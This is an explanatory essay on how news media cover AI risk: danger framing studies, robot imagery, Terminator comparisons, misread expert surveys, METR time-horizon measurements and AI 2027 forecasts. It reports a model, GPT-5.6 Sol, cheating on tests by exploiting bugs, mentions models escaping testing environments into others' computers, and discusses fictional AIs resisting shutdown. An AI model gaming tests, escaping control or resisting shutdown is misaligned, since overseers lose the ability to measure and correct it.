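*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews the literature and concludes that most other studies from these years also found coverage positive overall, although some noticed a slight drift towards the negative. The paper points out that six of the most comprehensive studies drew mainly on the New York Times, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

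### The year ChatGPT appeared

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They left out newspapers with a paywall because they wanted to know what people read on free sites. The articles date from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract gives the rise as tenfold.

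They then used a program to label the "frames" in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame is a type of situation with roles to fill. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up the Warning frame, with artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The researchers picked out the frames related to danger, including those for deception, weapons and crime.

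Before ChatGPT, 37.7% of articles contained at least one danger frame, and afterwards 44.8% did. The share of Warning frames tripled. Total coverage also grew, so the number of articles with a danger frame rose far more than the percentage did. Multiplying the shares by the monthly totals gives roughly 300 such articles in the first six months and 2,260 in the second. Readers who felt surrounded by alarming AI stories in the spring of 2023 were right, even though most AI stories still contained no danger frame.

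An article about software that catches fraudsters would probably contain a danger frame, even though it is good news about AI. Two people therefore read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and noted whether AI was the source of the danger or a defence against it. One found that AI was the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than 75% of the sentences in each period, and their disagreements can't easily explain a change this large.

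Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Mentions of extinction would probably fall into this group, but so would a vague remark about "the dangers of AI".

The rise in the share of articles with a danger frame is less certain than the hand-coded result, for two reasons. Articles mentioned AI more often after ChatGPT, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include a danger frame. The mix of outlets also changed, because Fox News and the Indian sites had published very little about AI in the earlier period. However, danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which having more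 sentences about AI in each article would not explain.

This study's period includes the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of that May, but it ends too soon after the statement to include most of the reporting that followed.

### Negative tone, any risk, and extinction

People arguing about this coverage often confuse three quantities: the share of articles that are negative overall, the share that mention any risk, and the share that mention extinction or AGI. An article that praises a new diagnostic tool and mentions privacy in its last paragraph counts only toward the second. An article that mocks the fear of extinction counts toward the third, even if it is cheerful about AI.

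Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% could include headlines about students cheating and neutral ones about product launches, as well as predictions of disaster. The analysis also covered only headlines, which tend to be more dramatic than the articles beneath them.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best figures for distinguishing coverage of any AI risk from coverage of extinction risk. It draws on English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, collected using 41 search terms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised the harmful effects and sorted them by type. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's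 counts.

| Articles | Number | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| All articles about AI | 42,853 | 100% |
| Describe some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 76% |
| Describe at least one harm or risk | 16,312 | 38% |
| Describe an existential risk | about 1,180 | 2.8% |

More than a third of the articles mentioned a harm or a risk, but only about one in 36 mentioned an existential one. Allaham and colleagues give the existential share as 7.24%, which is correct for the articles that mentioned a harm but much too high for AI coverage as a whole. Their existential category is also fairly broad, since it includes a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. The press paid far more attention to economic harms, which appeared in about a quarter of the articles that mentioned any harm, and to deception and manipulation, which appeared in 18.5%.

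GPT-4o did not sort the harms very well. Its F1 score averaged 0.60 across the categories, and it put 14.6% of the test cases into a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories, including existential risk, in which it found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. If it missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and all the labels it did apply were correct, the share would still be only about 4%. If some of those labels were wrong, the true share would be lower.

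Although 2.8% is a small share, those 1,180 articles work out at slightly more than one a day for almost three years, and the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links. The 2.8% is also an average over the whole period, so the share may have been much higher around the time of the extinction statement.

Politics affected which risks outlets reported. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the harm-related articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones, while environmental risks appeared in 0.7% and 2.4%. Outlets rated the least biased mentioned nearly every kind of risk less often than those at either end. The higher existential share on the right doesn't contradict the earlier finding that liberal papers were more averse to AI, because that study measured tone and this one counted mentions of a particular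 fear. By region, the existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% each, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same team, looked more closely at six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. About 40% of its 31,252 articles described a harm or a risk. This is close to the 38% in the larger study but hardly independent confirmation, since both papers drew on the same news database for the same period. The sorting was more reliable than in the larger study, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded examples. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI was most prominent in Australia, at 38.6%.

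This second paper has no category for extinction. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. That figure is weak evidence of panic because the category covers chatbots with weak safeguards as well as the end of civilisation. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about the chatbots, and right-leaning ones about mass harm and loss of control. The misuse category, which appeared in 43.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 36.2% in left-leaning ones, also covered different concerns. The right-leaning outlets worried that the government would make AI "woke", and the left-leaning ones that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

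None of these studies counted how many articles mention AGI. The share that do could be much larger than the share about existential risk, because companies also use the term to promote their products, and an article that predicts and welcomes AGI would not count as describing a harm.

Counting articles also gives the same weight to a story that nobody opened and one that millions read. Freethink mentions a since-deleted tweet in which the Guardian journalist Steve Rose said that his article on the worst scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as his article on the best ones. This is only one pair of articles, but if the pattern is common, extinction makes up a larger share of what people read than of what journalists write, and critics who remember mostly frightening stories may be accurately describing what they read.

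The most recent articles in these samples are from October 2024, almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the other warnings of September 2026. No published count appears to cover 2026. The number of articles about extinction must have risen that September, but their share of AI coverage also depends on how much journalists wrote about other AI topics, such as products and the effect on jobs. Researchers could measure that share by repeating the 27-country study with the same search terms and an added category for AGI.

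## Robot pictures and the story of a machine uprising

Nearly all of those counts are based on the text of articles. Many complaints about the coverage concern its pictures, and a program that scores text does not detect images such as a metal skull at the top of the page.

### The pictures and where they come from

Critics repeatedly list the same few motifs. In *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI, Dihal and Duarte (2023) advise against white robots, human brains, the colour blue, screens of falling code like those in the Matrix films, and a robot hand touching a human one as in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. Leufer (2021), who collected bad examples, mocks the many pictures of robots typing on keyboards, which a machine could have no use for.

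Stories about danger often carry more menacing pictures, such as androids with guns, red eyes, and stills from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute as saying that when the institute first raised the dangers of AI, all the articles on its work "had a Terminator in it". She was speaking from memory, but the style has lasted. Early in 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover titled "Deadly Intelligence" showing an AI-generated head, half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red one.

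Picture desks have practical reasons for using robots. A language model is software and has no appearance. Marina Adami, who interviewed the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, admits that she has used such pictures herself, since the obvious alternatives are company logos and photographs of a chatbot on a screen. Mustaklem blames the stock libraries, the collections of ready-made pictures that newsrooms pay to use, because they offer little else for AI. She adds that journalists very rarely have a say in the final picture.

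In *Images of AI*, Vrabič Dežman (2025) reports that a Google Images search for "artificial intelligence" in January 2025 returned brains, blue backgrounds and white humanoid robots. He describes a loop in which anonymous, poorly paid workers make the pictures, while search engines and stock platforms rank the familiar ones highest and media outlets use what they find there. Image generators now reinforce the loop because they learn from existing pictures. When he asked ChatGPT for a picture of AI, it produced a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain. He thinks the pictures help technology companies by making AI look inevitable, but that they persist more through inertia than intention. If he is right, a robot picture above a story is poor evidence that the editor wanted to frighten readers.

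### What a robot picture adds to a story

Warnings about AGI usually concern software. The models that broke out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026 got into other people's computers without robot bodies. Someone who sees a picture of an armed android above such a warning could reasonably conclude that AI becomes dangerous only once somebody builds robots. The picture can therefore exaggerate what machines do now and understate the argument about what they might do later. Some serious scenarios do include robots, such as the one Ramkumar described on PBS, but in those the robots are equipment that the software takes over.

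Pictures of robots with red eyes and bared metal jaws suggest that the machines hate people, but the argument for concern about artificial general intelligence does not depend on hatred. Pictures of android armies suggest a sudden uprising. Some researchers do expect a sudden takeover, while others expect people to lose control gradually as they hand over more decisions to AI.

Picture editors have no equivalent of the word "could", which headline writers can add to signal doubt, so a forecast about future systems ends up beside a picture of a machine that looks finished.

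The glowing brain is less frightening, but it may mislead readers more about AGI in particular. Mustaklem thinks it leads people to believe that machines already think as humans do. The picture conveys the same idea as the 1946 headlines that called ENIAC an "electronic brain". Dihal and Duarte object to humanoid pictures because showing a machine acting alone hides the people who built it and decided to use it.

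These are experts' interpretations, and only experiments can show whether ordinary readers draw the same conclusions. Vrabič Dežman strongly dislikes the pictures but thinks they "have left few fooled".

### How common the pictures are

For years, nobody had good figures on how often the press illustrated AI stories with robots and brains. In *The robot or the brain?*, a proposal to train a program to sort AI pictures, Lock noted that the evidence was anecdotal. Image search results don't fill the gap, because they show the pictures editors can choose from, which may differ from the ones newspapers print.

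A later study of press pictures by a German team gives the critics less support than they might expect. The team coded 818 pictures from six national newspapers and magazines, all from articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle. It compared 2019 with the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
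| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects identified in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Computers, as a share of objects | 9% | 13% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |

The percentages are shares of objects, and a picture of a scientist beside a robot contains two objects. Robots appeared in at most about 23% of pictures in 2019 and at most about 10% in the later period. Nearly all the later robots were humanoid. But by far the most common object was a person, usually someone the article was about, and only 8% of the later articles on generative AI had a picture of a robot.

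The team also concluded that pictures of robots mostly suited the articles they accompanied, but its standard was rather generous. It accepted robots with articles about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because engineers use the method in robotics, although they also use it to train Go programs and chatbots.

Earlier studies differ on how prominent robots are in pictures of AI. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group pictures from AITopics, a website that collects AI news, into ten clusters, which they then interpreted themselves. They identified three visual frames, including sensationalism, which was conveyed through colours and symbols. According to the German team's summary of this work, robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. A separate comparison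 of news photographs found people in 72% of the New York Times's AI pictures and 85% of China Daily's. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the German team's, because the outlets differ and the decline the German team found came after 2019.

None of these figures is specific to AGI risk. In the 27-country study of English-language news, about one AI article in 36 mentioned an existential risk. If the German proportion was similar, every German article that mentioned such a risk could have carried a picture of the Terminator without much effect on the total. The German count also left out tabloids, which published few illustrated articles on AI in those years.

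In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) looked at articles about the risks and dangers of AI in German quality media from January to September 2024. He observes that journalists often illustrate these dangers with robots, androids and code from science fiction. A critic who mostly reads such articles may therefore see robots constantly, even though they are uncommon in AI coverage as a whole.

### Is AGI risk like The Terminator?

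People who fear AGI dislike the comparison with science fiction at least as much as people who think the fear is overblown. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" will find the subject ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, said in 2018 that people on every side were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article.

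The other complaint is that coverage of killer robots obscures the harms of ordinary software. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, responded to the Spiegel cover with *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), which argues that the magazine lumped language models, drones, combat jets and Chinese robots together in a story of apocalypse. Meanwhile, banks use software to help decide who gets a loan, and employers use it in recruitment. This is partly a disagreement about which stories editors should run. The institute also objects that the article described AI-guided weapons vividly but never used the term "autonomous weapon systems", under which states have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. The article therefore didn't give readers the term they would need to follow those talks.

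A pseudonymous writer called skluug, who claims no expertise, defends the comparison with *The Terminator* in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. Skluug argues that stories about rogue AI are plausible for the same reasons as the real risk, namely that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skluug therefore thinks "yes" is the honest answer when someone asks whether the danger is like the film, since the question isn't about time travel.

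Skluug's best evidence is the dialogue. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Neither explanation mentions hatred. Skynet acts to preserve itself, which is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Skluug suspects that critics are confusing Skynet with the machines in *The Matrix*, whose spokesman does call humanity a plague.

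Skluug concedes that the films show a fairly even fight, whereas people would have little chance against a real superintelligence, but thinks this makes the risk "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it. Skluug also describes a correction that went wrong. Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that an AI disaster would not look like the film, drawing on a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, which made the scenario seem less like the film than it was. Christiano later agreed that this reading was mistaken and said that he had counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

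Piper and skluug are both guessing how audiences will react. Piper expects the comparison to *The Terminator* to make people laugh, while skluug expects people to feel confused or misled if they hear that the risk is nothing like the film and then hear about machines killing everyone.

Skluug is right about Skynet's motive. But in the speech about pulling the plug, Skynet also becomes "self aware", and the argument for concern doesn't require that. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar point in its criticism of stories about consciousness, evil and robots. Skluug also defends the film's plot, whereas newspapers usually print a still from it, and someone looking at a metal skeleton with a gun learns nothing about why Skynet attacked. Even Piper, who knows the subject well, associated the film with a hatred that isn't in its script. A reporter can make the comparison accurately in two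 sentences by explaining that a real system might also resist being switched off, but wouldn't have to become self-aware first or have any robots.

### Better Images of AI

In December 2021 a group of researchers, artists and campaigners opened Better Images of AI, a free picture library. A British organisation, We and AI, coordinates it, and the BBC's research and development department contributed research and artwork. According to the launch announcement, carried by infoDOCKET (2021), the first pictures covered subjects such as computer vision and the "click workers" who label training data. AI4Media, a research network, later commissioned three artists and held an open call, which added 14 pictures about human labour, power and resource extraction.

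The library's organisers consulted more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and the arts before Dihal and Duarte published their guide. It sets out four principles:

- **Honesty:** show what the system can do and nothing more.
- **Humanity:** show people working with AI, and don't depict AI as a person.
- **Necessity:** leave AI out of the picture if another part of the story would serve better, such as the farm in a story about farming.
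- **Specificity:** match the picture to the type of AI in the story.

An editor following these rules might illustrate the imaginary shutdown test described earlier with a photograph of the researcher or a screenshot of the altered script.

Honesty is the hardest of the four to apply to AGI, because AGI is a forecast. The guide warns against extrapolating "into an unlikely future" and calls fears of imminent superintelligence unrealistic, but experts dispute this. Its statement that AI technologies are "highly specialised" also fits poorly with general-purpose language models. An editor can still follow most of its advice without settling either question, for example by using a photograph of the person making the forecast, which implies nothing about whether the forecast is correct.

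Evidence about who uses the library is scattered. Mustaklem says the Guardian "sometimes seems to be using" it. iMEdD, a journalism organisation, used the library to illustrate its reprint of an essay from The Conversation (2026) that criticised robot and brain imagery. According to AIhub, the cover of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* has a picture from the library. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* recommends the project's guide to the university's researchers. Several of these users were already interested in how people portray AI, so they are probably not typical of a busy picture desk.

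Mustaklem found that none of the library's pictures suited a healthcare client of hers. Dihal and Duarte reported that they lacked the money to meet demand for pictures and advice. Vrabič Dežman, who supports the project, argues that better pictures will make little difference while search engines and stock platforms keep promoting the old ones.

No published study appears to have tested whether the library has changed which pictures newsrooms choose. Robots became less common in the German press after it opened, but the researchers who counted them suggest this was because ChatGPT gave journalists something real to show and a more ordinary idea of what AI looks like. In the later period, ChatGPT and chips were the computer elements that appeared most often. But not every newsroom gave up robots for good. Der Spiegel, one of the six publications in the German count, published its metal skull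 more than four years after the library opened.

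## Errors about dates, probabilities and expert surveys

Careful forecasters express uncertainty by giving a probability, a range of dates and the conditions under which the forecast holds. These details take up space, and a headline can omit all of them.

Suppose a forecaster writes that, unless governments intervene, she sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 (her median) and a 90% chance by 2080. The headline "AGI will arrive in 2040, expert predicts" presents her median as a definite prediction, although she thinks there is an even chance that AGI will come later, perhaps decades later. "AGI could be here by 2030" is true but gives only the early end of her range, which she considers unlikely. Both headlines omit her condition that governments don't intervene. If another newspaper then writes that "experts" expect AGI in 2040, it attributes one person's forecast to experts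 in general.

### What a panel of experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, using a demanding definition: a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

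According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. When asked to assume that this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

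"Experts expect AGI in 2050" is wrong because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. If the panel does agree, there is a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Even the 40% is only an approximation, because multiplying two medians may not give the median of people's combined estimates. In a hypothetical panel of three, one member gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The second member says 80% and 50%, and the third says 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Multiplying each member's own two figures instead gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

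The panel also forecast its own future opinion. AGI could exist for years before most panellists agreed that it did, or a majority could declare it too early. A reporter who leaves this out has some excuse, because the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake when it launched the panel. It presented a forecast of what panellists would say as if it were a plain probability. Readers objected, the pseudonymous writer titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One heading in the 2026 post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the condition appears only in the text below, so a journalist who copied the heading would misreport the forecast.

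### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

This claim comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of three questions that mentioned extinction. The table gives shortened versions.

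| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

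The popular claim could be based on either the first question or the third. On the first, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median answer to the third was 10%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. But AI Impacts asked only random subsets of respondents the second and third questions, and the published data contain 149 answers to one and 162 to the other.

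None of the questions was about extinction alone. The second and third also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives. The respondents were researchers who had published at two conferences, not AI researchers in general. "A 10% chance" should also be "at least a 10% chance". The claim also leaves out how much the respondents disagreed, as a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. A newspaper could fit most of this into one sentence: "About half of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction, while a quarter saw no chance."

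The third question should not have had a higher median than the second. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story may have sounded more plausible. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) adds that the median fell close to the divide between people who wrote 5% and people who wrote 10%. A few more answers on one side could have halved or doubled the number in the headlines.

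AI Impacts lists citations of the survey in Bloomberg, Vox, the Economist and Politico, and five in the New York Times. One of the Times pieces was headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us", but the survey's respondents were researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences, and they may not have helped build the most powerful systems.

### The larger survey of 2023

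AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six venues and received responses from 2,778 people, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The phrase "half of researchers" therefore matches only the top of that range.

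The 38% came from the question about extremely bad outcomes, for which the 2022 figure was 48%. Concern on this measure fell over the year in which ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. The larger number of venues is unlikely to explain the fall, because researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its answers to critics.

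When the 2023 survey results came out in January 2024, the headlines were about the median. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, makes the middle answer in a long list of guesses sound like a figure that researchers had worked out together. Readers can also take a median of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster, a mistake that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against.

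IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the median of 5% a "mean prediction". The two can differ greatly, because a few very worried people can raise the mean without moving the median. In 2022 the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%.

The dates in the survey depended even more on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events sound almost identical, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are about 70 years apart. The question format also mattered. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put the automation of all tasks 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities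 for fixed years put it 34 years away. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of automating all tasks by 2027, so a reporter could accurately quote 2027, 2047 or 2116 from the same paper.

### How far to trust the surveys

Some researchers thought the survey was slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required people to assume that a machine would one day be able to outperform humans at everything. The second objection is fair for the question about extremely bad outcomes, but the other two questions in the 2022 table did not require that assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

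Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, of Hugging Face, pointed out that it omitted the main conferences on AI ethics and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism. The magazine's headline went further than its article, which quoted people who thought the survey might be biased but contained no measurement of any exaggeration.

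Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the criticism that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners therefore can't have produced the result.

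This defence also shows the limits of the number, because the "very little" option included people who could not remember thinking about the question before, and their estimates are first impressions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes that publishing papers on one type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at forecasting trends across the whole field. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but that they do disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support that conclusion well, but they are poor evidence for the size of the risk.

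### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that is easy to misread because it is given in hours. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how often the model succeeds. It then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

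The hours in a model's time horizon refer to how long a person would need for a task, not how long the AI can work alone. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) says the figure "is not a measure of continuous runtime". A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, or run all night and fail. The horizon also does not mean that an employer could give the model any five-hour job, because the test tasks all involve software and the model fails half of those that would take a person five hours.

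A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, a record when METR published it. At 80% success, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave both figures, and the word "some" in its headline preserved part of the uncertainty.

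The British radio station Coast FM told readers in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of software tasks that AI could complete at a fixed success rate. Opus 4.5 set a record at one success rate but hardly improved at the other, so how much "better" it was depends on which success rate a reader cares about.

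In June 2026 METR had trouble producing a number for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task did not allow. METR (2026) reported the result in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
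| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Other test results and the long-term trend led it to think Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

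The headline "New AI can work alone for 270 hours" would therefore make two mistakes. It would confuse the time people need for a task with the time the AI runs, and it would use a figure far outside the range in which METR considers its tests reliable. The figure of 11.3 hours follows METR's normal rule, but a report that gave it alone would omit the interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer used that figure to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, although the interval is too wide to support such a fine ranking. Still, both eWeek and Transformer mentioned the measurement problem in their headlines, where most readers would see it.

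### What doubled at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with wide uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

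The first sentence of ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was "developing" its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader could take this to mean that the company now needs half as long to build a model, but METR's main evidence was the rate at which scores rose on an index of tests. Writing for a French technology site, Thomas explained the difference with invented numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*: if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate has doubled. He advised readers who see the figure to ask what has doubled, since it doesn't show when the next Claude will come out.

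In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed this estimate among its key takeaways and correctly called it self-reported. Infobae reported that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

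Outsiders cannot easily check even the central estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. METR also warned that its index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, automating more research could speed up progress further. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data later that month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. The headline "AI progress has doubled" is therefore too broad, because the result comes from one company.

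### AI 2027 and its moving dates

METR's report soon changed the dates in the best-known AGI forecast, AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI agents become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

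*AI 2027* describes one possible course of events in detail, but it has a year in its title. The uncertainty was public at launch, when one of the contributors wrote a post for Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo has since said that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. The group therefore shares the blame with reporters who treated 2027 as its firm prediction.

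In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. Its central estimates were May 2031 for an automated coder, a system that can develop software almost unaided, and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, told Japanese readers that these were representative values from a probability model, not dates on which anything was certain to happen. But the headline, a question, applied the 2031 date to *AGI* instead of the automated coder.

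After the Guardian covered the revision in January 2026, other European outlets retold the story with headlines about the end of the world:

- Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, in Bulgaria, announced that AI's destruction of humanity "is postponed".
- tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, in Croatia, asked whether the AI apocalypse was postponed.
- Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, in Romania, said that the end was coming later and AI would no longer destroy the world soon.

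The new forecast moved the estimate for automated programming and superintelligence. It gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as all three articles explained further down, so it could not have postponed it. Antena 3 also changed the original scenario by placing the extinction ending in the middle of the 2030s. Dnes.bg and tportal, working from the same Guardian report, placed it in the middle of 2030.

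The headlines also made the change of mind look larger than it was. The new forecast was about four years later than the year in the title, but Kokotajlo described it as only a little later than the team had expected when it published.

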